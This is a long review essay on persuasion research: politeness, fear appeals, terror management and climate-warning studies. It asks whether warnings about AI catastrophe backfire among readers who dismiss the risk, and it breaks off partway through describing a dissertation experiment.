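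Politeness reduces reactance fairly reliably, but it also makes messages somewhat less interesting. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people imagined that they were about to do something unwise, such as ordering fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and told a chatbot about it. The chatbot corrected them bluntly, politely, or in a hesitant style that seemed to let disapproval slip before softening the advice. The averages below are on seven-point scales.

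| Chatbot's style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 |
| Hesitant | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

The polite chatbot was the most persuasive, but people found it dull. The hesitant one annoyed them about as much as the blunt one but was more persuasive, so reactance cannot have been the only thing that affected persuasion. Cox and colleagues asked people to rate how persuasive the restaurant advice was, but did not check whether they followed it.

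Humour has worked less well. In the vaccination experiment, some posts included a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child need not worry about what was in the vaccine. The joke did not soften the effect of the forceful wording. People who found it funny showed less reactance, but it also increased reactance by another route, and that increase was nearly twice as large as the reduction. The researchers suspected that the joke made the health agency look flippant. A joke in a warning about AI catastrophe would run the same risk.

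Other ways of reducing reactance have had mixed results. Stories seem to help, perhaps because people don't notice that someone is trying to persuade them. In an experiment by Moyer-Gusé and Nabi, students saw less intent to persuade in a television drama about teenage pregnancy than in a factual programme on the same subject. Richards and Banas reduced reactance in 2015 by warning people that the next message might make them feel pressured, but in a 2017 follow-up the warning failed in one experiment and worked only with mild wording in another. Emphasising gains instead of losses made no difference in Li and Shi's analysis.

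Hu, Boman and Warner (2021) found that a health message seemed less threatening when it presented the issue as distant both in time and socially. An AI warning written that way would lose much of its urgency.

Softening a warning can reduce reactance but also weaken the warning's claim. Suppose a writer replaces "you must accept that AI could kill us all" with "you might consider whether AI could be dangerous". In the earlier example, this might cut the increase in reactance from 0.4 to 0.1, which by itself would raise persuasion by 0.09 standard deviations. But if the weaker claim also lowers the direct effect from 0.25 to 0.15, the total effect falls slightly, from 0.13 to 0.12. A writer would do better to drop "you must accept that" and keep the claim about AI as strong as the evidence allows.

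## Do frightening messages make people deny the threat?

Campaigners have long disagreed about whether frightening people helps. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American group that campaigns against drug abuse, thinks they don't work. Critics argue that frightened people often try to reduce their fear instead of the danger. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung might decide that doctors exaggerate rather than throw away his cigarettes. An AI warning would backfire if it led readers to dismiss the danger in the same way.

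### Two judgements, one after the other

The best-known theory of when people choose denial is the extended parallel process model. Witte (1992) developed it in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* from earlier work by Howard Leventhal, which distinguished controlling a danger from controlling one's fear of it. In the model, a reader makes two judgements.

She first appraises the threat, judging how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, she stops there and the message has no effect. The diagram in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* and Columbia University's lecture outline *The Extended Parallel Process Model* both include this outcome, although it rarely comes up in arguments about fear.

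If the threat seems serious, a person becomes afraid and considers whether she can protect herself. To think she can, she has to believe both that the recommended action would work and that she could carry it out. A smoker may be sure that quitting prevents cancer but doubt that he can quit.

People try to control the danger by following a warning's advice if they believe that the advice works and that they can follow it. Otherwise, they try to control their fear. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who persuade themselves that they can text safely. Other people avoid the subject or get angry at the message. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), strong fear appeals produced the most defensive responses when they gave people little reassurance that the advice would work and that they could follow it.

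Only some of these defences would lower a reader's belief in the danger. Someone who turns the page because an article upsets him may still think the danger is just as likely.

### A warning without hope

Suppose the insurance clerk's newspaper article says that AI may kill everyone and that nothing an individual does will make any difference. The harm could hardly be more severe, and the article rules out any useful response, so the model's prediction depends on how likely the reader thinks the harm is.

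The clerk's estimate is 2 in 100, so she perceives little threat and never considers what she could do about it. The model predicts that she won't respond.

Her husband has no firm opinion and would have said 10 in 100. The article raises his estimate to 25, which frightens him, and then tells him that he is helpless. To feel better, he reminds himself that people have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong. The article has failed to persuade him if his estimate falls back to 10, and it has backfired if his estimate falls to 5.

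| Reader | Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk | Low | Not considered | No response |
| Her husband, told that he is helpless | High | Low | Denial, avoidance or anger |
| Her husband, told of a step he thinks would help | High | High | Takes the step |

The model doesn't determine how far the husband's denial will go. Once his estimate is back at 10, most of the fear the article caused should be gone, and with it his reason for denying the danger. His estimate would fall below 10 only if denial overshot, or if the original estimate had been bothering him too. So even when fear leads to denial, the message seems more likely to fail than to backfire.

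Fear-driven denial is therefore mainly a danger with people whom a warning has begun to convince. People don't need to defend themselves against a threat unless they take it fairly seriously, and dismissive people, by definition, do not. A very vivid article might frighten the clerk despite her opinion, but it would first have to persuade her a little.

Campaigners' experience seems to fit this. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, says most people first react with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and that fear often comes only after they have thought about the subject for a long time. In Witte's model, fear comes first and causes the denial. A supporter of the model could reply that people suppress their fear too quickly to notice it, though this would be hard to test with a survey. PauseAI is also reporting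 an impression rather than a measurement.

A hopeless message may be most harmful to people who are already worried. *defeatism as disempowerment*, a forum post from 2026, argues that people who write about the danger should avoid defeatist language because AI safety depends on public pressure for regulation. That is good advice under Witte's model, but it hardly applies to the clerk.

### The search for conditions that cause backfire

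Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, assembled what was then the largest collection of fear-appeal experiments, covering 127 articles, 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, some people saw a frightening message and others saw a less frightening one, a neutral one or nothing. The researchers compared the groups' attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

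On average, the frightening messages moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, with a 95% range of 0.22 to 0.35. The researchers looked for signs that journals had favoured successful experiments and found none.

They also tested 16 predictions about when fear appeals work best or do harm. According to one old theory, too much fear makes people reject a message. In the 21 samples where this could be tested, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones. The difference was −0.05, with a range of −0.34 to 0.24, so a moderate loss from extra fear remains possible.

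The weaker prediction about efficacy is that a fear appeal persuades less when it does not reassure people that they can protect themselves, and the stronger prediction is that it backfires. Messages with this reassurance had an average effect of 0.43, and messages without it had an effect of 0.21. The effect without reassurance was smaller but clearly positive, which supports the weaker prediction and contradicts the stronger one.

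Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody had identified any circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. But the results they averaged varied by much more than chance would explain, and dozens of the 248 samples had negative estimates, so some messages may well have backfired for reasons the researchers did not code. Some comparison groups also saw a milder message rather than none, as in the research on reactance.

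### The dispute over efficacy

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had already reached a more pessimistic conclusion from far fewer experiments in *Threatening communication*. They found only six studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, not just what they intended. In these studies, a threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, and then by 0.31 standard deviations. They advised campaigners to use threatening messages only after a pilot study had shown that the campaign raised efficacy.

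After the larger meta-analysis appeared, Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) again argued that fear changes behaviour only in rare circumstances and that people with low efficacy react defensively. Several groups of researchers published objections. Both sides agree that frightening people who feel unable to act does little good at best, but they disagree about whether it does harm.

The six studies can't settle whether frightening messages make people deny the threat. They found that threat had no effect when efficacy was low, so those messages failed to persuade people but didn't push them the other way. In the larger meta-analysis, the figures of 0.43 for messages with reassurance and 0.21 for messages without it come mostly from different experiments. The messages with reassurance may have covered easier subjects, such as a single vaccination instead of a lifelong diet.

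Experiments that tested fear both with and without reassurance avoid this problem. Tannenbaum and colleagues list results from several, including five with more than 100 people in each comparison: Chu (1966), Muthusamy and colleagues (2009), Wong and Cappella (2009), Duke and colleagues (2014), and France and colleagues (2014). The table shows how much a more frightening message added to persuasion, in standard deviations.

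| Experiment | Little or no reassurance | With reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Chu | +0.36 | +1.71 |
| Muthusamy and colleagues | −0.20 | +0.08 |
| Wong and Cappella | −0.01 | +0.81 |
| Duke and colleagues | +0.41 | +0.67 |
| France and colleagues | +0.65 | +0.48 |

Reassurance helped in four of the five experiments. Without it, frightening messages worked in three and had no effect in Wong and Cappella's. The only clearly negative estimate, −0.20, has a margin of error of about 0.35, so it could easily be due to chance.

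Smaller experiments fit the critics' account better. Without reassurance, the effect was −0.55 in an experiment by Self and Rogers and −0.60 in one by Smalec and Klingle, while with reassurance it was strongly positive in both. But the two negative estimates come from only 42 and 22 people.

Fukada's experiment on syphilis testing, published in 1975, also varied the speaker's credibility. With a credible speaker, fear had an effect of 0.58 without reassurance and 0.89 with it. With a less credible speaker, the effects were −0.19 and 0.31. Each figure comes from only 76 women, so the negative one may be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that a frightening message has less persuasive effect to lose when people distrust the speaker, as when an AI company warns the clerk.

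### More recent tests

Research during the COVID-19 pandemic mostly found that fear made little difference. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, about 370 people read either a more or a less threatening article. Their intentions to follow health measures were practically the same, averaging 57.99 and 58.12. But the more threatening article raised perceived threat by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, perhaps because people were already hearing about the virus every day.

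*No significant association of repeated messages with changes in health compliance*, a test of Witte's model, found no significant link between perceived threat and people's intention to follow health advice. The researchers suggested that perceived threat may have to reach a certain level before people respond, and that increases beyond that level make no difference. If so, their participants may already have been above it. The clerk is probably far below it, and would still be below it if a warning raised her estimate from 2 in 100 to 3 in 100.

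The evidence on vaccines is more favourable. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of those articles, by Sato and Takasaki, measured behaviour. They found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated. In an experiment described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, photographs of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

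### From smoking to extinction

Most of these experiments dealt with dangers that nobody seriously disputes. A smoker who reads a frightening leaflet usually knows that cigarettes cause cancer, and the leaflet is meant to get him to quit. An AI warning has to persuade the clerk that the danger exists. A leaflet can make someone intend to wear a seat belt without changing how likely he thinks a crash is. Tannenbaum and colleagues did not pool measures of belief in a danger, so their average of 0.29 doesn't show how much a warning would change the clerk's estimate.

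Health leaflets recommend actions that people can take themselves and that doctors know to be effective, whereas no one can prevent an AI catastrophe alone and experts disagree about what would work. Two thirds of the participants were women, and fear appeals worked somewhat better in samples with more women. The participants' average age was about 23. Dismissive people are probably older, although the meta-analysis found no sign that the average age of a sample affected the results.

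In experiments published in 1974, Smart and Fejer gave people frightening information about either marijuana or an invented drug. The warnings about the invented drug had a very large effect (1.66 standard deviations). The marijuana warnings had almost no effect on people who did not use it (−0.05) and a slightly negative one on people who did (−0.17, with a margin of error of about 0.25). A plausible explanation is that participants already had opinions about marijuana, and the users also had experience of it. The clerk has used chatbots and has an opinion about AI warnings, so she probably resembles the marijuana users more than the people warned about the invented drug. On that evidence, a frightening article would change her opinion little.

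A few experiments dealt with threats to society rather than to individual health. In the 13 samples on the environment and society, the average effect was 0.24, close to the overall figure, with a range of 0.02 to 0.45. In 1965, Powell compared threats to listeners themselves, to their families and to the nation. The threat to the family persuaded people, the threat to the listener seemed to put them off, and the threat to the nation had no effect. Each comparison included fewer than 30 men, so this ranking is uncertain.

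Dividing threat into severity and susceptibility is probably more useful for AI. Messages that emphasised only how bad a harm would be had an average effect of 0.23, compared with 0.43 for those that emphasised only how likely it was to affect the reader. The two ranges overlap, so the difference may not be real. But the case for emphasising likelihood to dismissive readers doesn't depend on it. The clerk already agrees that extinction would be terrible, so a more vivid description would add nothing. Only an argument about likelihood addresses her doubt that it will happen.

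For the same reason, a hopeful ending may do little for her. If the article closed with a petition and explained how petitions have changed laws before, her husband might sign it instead of talking himself out of his fear. But she has no fear to relieve, and she may not read that far.

### Do people reject messages that remind them of death?

Terror management theory predicts that a warning can backfire even if the clerk doesn't believe it. According to the theory, knowing that we will die causes deep anxiety, which people control by holding on to their self-esteem and to a worldview that gives their lives meaning. A reminder of death makes them cling to both more tightly.

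The theory distinguishes two kinds of defence. Right after a reminder of death, people try to push it out of their minds, for example by disputing the information that reminded them. Later, when they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they defend their worldview and look for ways to feel good about themselves. In a typical experiment, participants write about their own death without hearing of any particular danger. An article about extinction could therefore set off these defences even in a reader who thinks the forecast is nonsense, as long as it makes her think about dying.

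Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply the theory to AI. They argue that a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may catch people's attention, but that most will then actively dismiss it because it triggers their defences against thoughts of death. They recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children instead. They cite earlier work on terror management, the low number of internet searches for "AI extinction" and their own test, in which messages about extinction ranked last. This evidence doesn't show that such messages lower anyone's belief in the risk.

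Some of their other examples count against the theory. They report a surge of public interest in AI after news stories about teenagers who died by suicide, and those stories are also about death. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion and policy. They explain that people could connect the film with bombed cities they had lived through or seen in pictures, and that any parent can imagine losing a child. That may be right, but it would mean that people's reactions depend on whether they can relate a danger to their own lives, not on whether it reminds them of death.

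Trippenbach and colleagues give two further reasons why extinction messages fail. People underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, and they find it hard to engage with dangers outside their experience. These reasons would explain why a warning leaves people indifferent, but not why it would make them more dismissive than before.

The fear-appeal experiments test this more directly, because 89 of the 248 samples saw a message that used the word "death". When researchers measured the results on the same day, these messages persuaded people on average, but their effect was 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages without the word. Reminders of death may therefore weaken a message, though the two sets of messages also covered different subjects. When researchers waited more than two weeks to measure the results, the death messages had an effect of 0.35. Terror management theory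 predicts such a rise, but the ranges overlapped, so Tannenbaum and colleagues counted the prediction as unsupported.

Only one category in the meta-analysis had a negative average effect. In its 18 samples, the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as a suntan or a daring style of driving. The average was −0.11, with a range of −0.41 to 0.18, so the effect could be zero. *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model* found that Witte's model predicted people's responses well when a message threatened them with arrest or serious injury. When the message threatened them with death, a better predictor was how much their self-image depended on the behaviour. The self-image of readers who pride themselves on seeing through hype may similarly depend on dismissing AI warnings, but none of these experiments asked people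 to give up an opinion of that kind.

The theory's central finding has also failed to replicate in a large study. In 1994, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues reported that Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an essay praising the United States over one criticising it. In Many Labs 4, published in 2022, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,550 people and did not find the effect, whether or not researchers who had worked on the theory advised them. Some of the theory's defenders objected that several laboratories had recruited fewer people than planned, and reported finding the effect when they excluded those laboratories.

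The failed replication was large, which makes it better evidence than the mostly small studies behind the theory, although one failure doesn't refute a theory that hundreds of studies support. The same writing exercise also made no difference in Nyhan and Reifler's 2005 experiment. If thoughts of death don't reliably make people more protective of their own country, they are unlikely to make many people more certain that AI is harmless.

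People may still avoid the subject. The clerk could skip every article with "extinction" in the headline because she doesn't want to think about dying. Her estimate would then stay at 2 in 100 because she would never see the arguments that might have changed it. Most experiments would miss this, since they ask participants to read the message.

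## Did alarming climate messages harden climate sceptics?

Campaigners have warned about climate change for decades, always to audiences that included committed doubters, so researchers have had much longer to test climate warnings than AI warnings. The two groups of doubters are also similar in size in the United States. About 14% of Americans deny climate change, according to Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, while between 7% and 16% dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe.

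### One article with two endings

The claim that dire climate messages harden sceptics owes much to a 2011 paper, *Apocalypse Soon?*, in which Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that such messages threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. Suppose a man who is sure that people generally get what they deserve reads that rising seas will ruin families who did nothing to cause them. Accepting the forecast would weaken his faith in justice, so he may doubt it instead. If the article ends with a way to prevent the damage, he can accept the forecast and keep his faith.

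In the first experiment, participants rated statements such as "I believe that, by and large, people get what they deserve". They then read a news article that began with findings from the United Nations' panel of climate scientists. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, half of them read an ending that warned of apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one about solutions, such as new technology. According to the summary in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), among people who believed strongly in a just world, the dire ending increased scepticism about climate change and the ending about solutions reduced it. People with a weak belief in a just world did not respond this way.

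In the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change people's belief in a just world. They asked 45 people online to unscramble sentences. Half worked on sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the rest on sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". The first group then scored 29% higher on scepticism about climate change and 21% lower on willingness to reduce their carbon footprint, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*.

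Neither experiment compared people who saw a warning with people who saw none. Everyone in the first experiment read an article, so any rise in scepticism was relative to people who read the hopeful ending or to the readers' own earlier answers. The second compared people who had unscrambled different sentences, with only about 22 people in each group. For an 80% chance of a significant result with groups that small, the true effect would have to be about 0.83 standard deviations, almost three times the average effect of a frightening health message.

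The theory is also about people who believe in a just world, who aren't necessarily sceptics. Even if the theory is right, it predicts backfire only among sceptics who hold that belief.

Feinberg and Willer, with two colleagues, later said that their original studies were too small to be reliable and that public opinion on climate change had shifted. Willer and colleagues proposed repeating the work with 6,860 people.

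### Republicans and distant farmers

For *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, Hart and Nisbet (2012) recruited 240 adults at shopping malls in a rural part of New York state and assigned a third of them to read nothing. The others read an invented news story about how climate change could help spread diseases such as West Nile virus to people who work outdoors. It included the names and photographs of eight farmers. All of these readers saw the same faces, but half were told that the farmers lived nearby and half that they lived in Georgia or France.

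Everyone then answered three questions about government action on climate change, including whether to raise taxes on businesses with high emissions. On average, neither story changed support. But the story about distant farmers raised support among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans, compared with people who had read nothing. Hart and Nisbet called the drop among Republicans a boomerang effect, the older name in persuasion research for a message that moves people the opposite way from the one intended. The story about local farmers had no clear effect on Republicans.

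Hart and Nisbet say they predicted the reversal, which makes it more credible than one found by searching through subgroups. But each group had only about 80 people, and the average participant leaned slightly towards the Democrats, so there were probably no more than a few dozen Republicans in each. The estimate for Republicans also comes from an equation fitted to everyone's answers, as in Nyhan and Reifler's weapons experiment. It is for someone at 4.5 on a scale where 4 means leaning Republican and 6 means strongly Republican.

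Their explanation was that Republicans identified less with distant victims and so saw less reason to help them. Republicans did say they had less in common with the distant farmers than with the local ones, and people who identified less with the farmers supported climate policy less. This could explain why the distant story did worse than the local one, but it can't easily explain why it did worse than no story, because people who read nothing had no farmers to identify with.

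The experiment also measured support for climate policies. Hart and Nisbet asked whether humans were causing climate change, but they used the answers only to adjust their estimates. So a Republican who read about French farmers may have become more hostile to new taxes without becoming more doubtful about climate change.

A later experiment found reversals more widely. In *Boomerangs versus javelins* (2016), Republicans read short texts that encouraged government action or personal involvement against climate change. Many of the texts backfired, and readers also became less torn about the issue, a kind of hardening that a question about belief alone could miss. RealClimate (2016), a climate science blog, discussed the study and put the gap between Democrats and Republicans at around 40 percentage points on a range of climate questions. It argued that, with opinion so divided, researchers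 had rarely found framings that changed people's minds.

### The doom message in 63 countries

Much larger tests followed. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 treatments or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One treatment was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to arouse negative emotions. Others included writing a letter for a child to read in the future and reading about climate change as something close to home.

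Participants then rated statements about climate change, such as that it "poses a serious threat to humanity". They also rated nine policies, such as higher carbon taxes, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about how eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a tree to be planted for each page completed.

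| Outcome | Effect of the doom message on average | Effect on sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No fall | No fall reported |
| Support for climate policy | No fall | Fell |
| Willingness to share the fact | Rose by 12.1% | Rose |
| Trees planted | Fell | Appeared to fall |

None of the 11 treatments lowered average belief or policy support, but the gains were small. Making climate change feel closer raised belief the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The letter treatment raised policy support by 2.6 points. The doom message increased people's willingness to share more than any other treatment.

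The fall in tree planting isn't evidence that the message hardened sceptics in particular, because planting fell among believers too. Tiredness may explain part of the fall, since the task came last and the treatments that reduced planting took the longest. Some of the reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for time, so people may also have felt that a few trees were useless against so large a problem.

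More worryingly, the doom message reduced policy support among people whose initial belief was between 0 and about 65 on the 100-point scale. That range includes sceptics, whom Vlasceanu and colleagues define as people below 35, and many people who were unsure.

But the researchers did not measure anyone's belief before the message. They estimated it with a statistical model, so the result depends on how well the model identified the sceptics. Sceptics were probably few, since belief averaged 85.7. If one person in twenty was a sceptic, the doom group of roughly 5,000 people would have included about 250. Even if the model had identified all of them correctly, comparing them with 250 sceptics in the control group would reliably detect only effects of about 0.25 standard deviations or more.

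The researchers also tested 11 treatments on four outcomes, which made it more likely that a reversal would appear by chance. An appeal to work together, for instance, made the most sceptical people up to 12% less willing to share the fact. The researchers also excluded almost three in ten of the people who finished the study, because they had failed an attention check or a practice round. If the doom message irritated some sceptics into answering carelessly, their reactions are missing from the results.

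Several treatments, including the one that made climate change feel closer, still raised belief even among people whose belief scores started below 35. This fits Hart and Nisbet's finding that Republicans responded better to a story about local farmers than to one about distant farmers. The doom message also made sceptics more willing to share the fact about meat and dairy. That would be surprising if the message had hardened them in general, unless some of them wanted to make fun of the fact.

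### Reversals in policy support, but rarely in belief

Sinclair and her colleagues ran another tournament, with 17 treatments. They originally left out people who did not believe in climate change. After two critics, Loh and Ren, suggested that the treatments might backfire on deniers, the researchers repeated the analysis with those people included.

Sinclair and colleagues found no significant backfire on people's intentions to act, at any level of belief or political ideology. Among very conservative people, all 17 estimated effects were positive, and five were statistically significant. Among people who doubted climate change, 11 of the 17 were negative. The 17 estimates for doubters ranged from −0.15 to +0.14, each with a margin of error of about 0.18, so none was clearly different from zero, and a modest backfire remains possible. The difference between the two groups also shows why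 party or ideology is a poor substitute for asking people what they believe. Sinclair and colleagues report having since tested some of the treatments on nationally representative samples that included deniers, again without finding backfire.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* describes an experiment with 10,527 people. One message reported that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and another added that they agree it is a crisis. The first message corrected people's impressions of scientific opinion by 0.47 standard deviations but raised belief in climate change by no more than 0.10 and worry by only 0.05. It had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding the word "crisis" neither helped further nor did harm. Both messages worked better on right-leaning people and on people who trusted climate scientists less, probably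 because more of them had underestimated the agreement.

In several of these studies, the reversals concern support for action. Hart and Nisbet found a reversal in policy support, as did Vlasceanu and her colleagues with their doom message. The texts in *Boomerangs versus javelins* encouraged action too. Feinberg and Willer's small experiments are the main evidence that an alarming message makes people doubt climate change itself. A warning may therefore remind sceptics of taxes and regulations they dislike without making them more certain that the danger isn't real.

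*The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* notes that published replications of environmental framing studies are rare, and that the available ones have disappointed people hoping for a reliable method. A 2018 experiment found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults more worried and more willing to become activists. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* and did not find those effects.

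Describing environmental protection as patriotic, a promising way to reach defenders of the status quo, also gave mixed results. In a 2010 experiment with 41 students, Feygina and colleagues reported that this message made such people more willing to protect the environment. Kim, Stanley and colleagues repeated the experiment with 567 American adults in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* (2024). The message made no difference to how defenders of the status quo intended to behave, although it seemed to make the strongest defenders more willing to sign petitions.

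### What makes people angry at climate messages

Some recent experiments measured reactance to climate messages directly, and they suggest that demands on the reader provoke more of it than frightening forecasts do.

*Climate Change Doom Communication From a Fear Appeal Perspective* compared more and less threatening messages in two experiments, with 154 and 368 people. The more threatening versions did not increase reactance, scepticism, avoidance or denial of guilt, nor did they increase people's intentions to act or their acceptance of policies. Even the larger experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, and both experiments compared the threatening messages with milder ones rather than with no message.

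Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks (2024), in *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication*, varied the level of threat and the type of appeal, asking some readers to change their own behaviour and others to support a policy. The personal appeal made people feel that their freedom was more threatened and aroused more reactance. The frightening version made people more afraid, but it did not significantly change how they responded to the two kinds of appeal.

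In *Is it Up to Me or Them?*, the same researchers, Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks, tested 623 people with an article about transport. Participants again saw the personal appeal as a greater threat to their freedom than the policy appeal. They also found wording that pressed harder on the need to act more threatening than milder wording.

Facts alone can also annoy people. Researchers at LMU Munich ran two online experiments, one with more than 500 Instagram users and one with more than 1,100. Participants saw posts from a German public broadcaster on subjects such as air travel and smartphone use. Some posts gave only facts, while others also told readers they had a personal responsibility to act. The posts about responsibility aroused more reactance, but the facts-only posts aroused some too.

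The comments also differed. People who saw the posts with pressure often complained about limits on their freedom, while those who saw only facts more often questioned the quality of the science, cited references or suggested other things to do. Some in this second group were frustrated, though an editor could take their comments for calm disagreement. The Munich researchers did not report whether either group became more doubtful about climate change.

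A 2026 experiment by Bilfinger and colleagues randomly attributed messages to scientists or activists to test whether the speaker matters. According to Climate Matters, appeals to change personal behaviour lowered readers' opinions of the expertise, integrity and goodwill of both scientists and activists. Readers who think less of a speaker may give less weight to that speaker's next message, even if the first one did not change their minds.

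Scientists can argue for a cause without losing credibility. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, showed almost 1,000 Dutch people a scientist's text about putting more plants in gardens. Overall, readers found the scientist more credible when the text argued for more plants than when it was neutral. But few people strongly object to plants in gardens, so the result may not apply to a disputed policy.

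### How far the comparison with AI goes

Warnings about AI catastrophe resemble climate warnings in ways that could affect whether they backfire. Both ask people to accept a forecast they can't check, and both often lead to calls for government action. People who dislike the proposed solution then have a reason to deny the problem. Kim and colleagues describe research by Campbell and Kay, who found that Republicans denied climate change partly because they expected the solutions to harm the American economy. Campbell and Kay called this solution aversion. A programmer who expects to lose his job if AI development halts might similarly prefer to think the danger is hype.

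Everyday experience can also seem to contradict warnings about climate and AI. Hart and Nisbet cite an experiment by Schuldt and colleagues in which Republicans were more doubtful when a question mentioned "global warming" than when it mentioned "climate change". Schuldt's team suggested that any cold spell seems to disprove warming, while "climate change" can cover any unusual weather. Likewise, someone who has seen a chatbot get a simple question wrong may doubt a warning that AI could escape human control.

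AI warnings may be less likely to backfire than climate warnings because they mostly call for policies, whereas climate campaigns often ask people to fly less or eat less meat. In the German experiments, policies provoked less reactance than requests of that kind. AI warnings also don't have distant victims in Hart and Nisbet's sense, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the reader's neighbours too. But such a catastrophe would kill people regardless of what they deserved, so if Feinberg and Willer were right, a warning about it should threaten belief in a just world at least as much as a climate warning does.

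AI warnings also lack the expert agreement that climate campaigners can cite. Some AI researchers think a catastrophe is likely and others consider it far-fetched, so a writer could not honestly use the message of expert consensus that worked in 27 countries. Without that message, an AI warning should be less persuasive, but not more likely to backfire.

Americans are also less divided by party over AI than over climate change, so fewer people have a party position to defend when they read a warning about AI. But the division over AI is growing, and by September 2026 the share of liberals who worried that AI would end humanity was 17 points higher than the share of conservatives. The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether humans are the main cause of rising temperatures grew from 16 points in 2003 to 29 by 2008. The comparison is rough, because the polls asked different questions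 and the AI figures compare ideologies instead of parties. If the AI gap keeps growing, conservatives who dismiss the risk may become more like the Republicans in the climate experiments.

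## What have experiments with AI risk warnings found?

Researchers have tested far fewer warnings about AI than about climate change, and most of the tests are small. On average, the warnings made people a little more concerned, but an average can hide a backfire among the few people who dismiss the risk. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have identified people who dismiss the risk, randomly assigned some of them to see a warning and reported how they responded, so the evidence about this group is only indirect.

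### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest tests are three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as biased software and misinformation. The researchers randomly assigned people to read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

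In the first experiment, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how likely AI was to cause existential harm or be capable of causing it. The catastrophe headlines raised these ratings by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale, or 7% of the scale's range. In the third experiment, with 4,800 Americans that June, the rise on the same scale was 0.25 points (6%). On a 1-to-10 scale also used in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points (3%), which was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

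Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that their question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. A dismissive reader could accept that AI might one day be capable of terrible things and still think a catastrophe has almost no chance of happening.

Their article gives no results by prior belief, and we can learn little about a small group from the averages. If one participant in ten was dismissive and the headlines lowered those people's ratings by half a point, the average would still have risen by 0.28 if everyone else's ratings rose by 0.37. The researchers did balance their samples for ideology, so a large reversal among conservatives as a whole would have lowered the average noticeably.

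Even if Hoes and Gilardi had asked about people's beliefs beforehand, they could have detected only a fairly large backfire. With four groups of equal size, the third experiment had about 1,200 people in each. If 7% to 16% were dismissive, as in the polls, each group had 84 to 192 such people, far fewer than the 1,568 needed to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

Some evidence that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms appeared in the second experiment but not in the larger third one. In the second, with 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, the catastrophe headlines seemed to make people rate the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the third, the estimated effect was a 0.11-point increase, which could easily have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few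 odd results were to be expected.

### Fewer people at the bottom of the scale

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested whole articles instead of headlines. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining how future AI systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. One version described only the dangers, a second emphasised promising work on reducing them, and a third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was the control.

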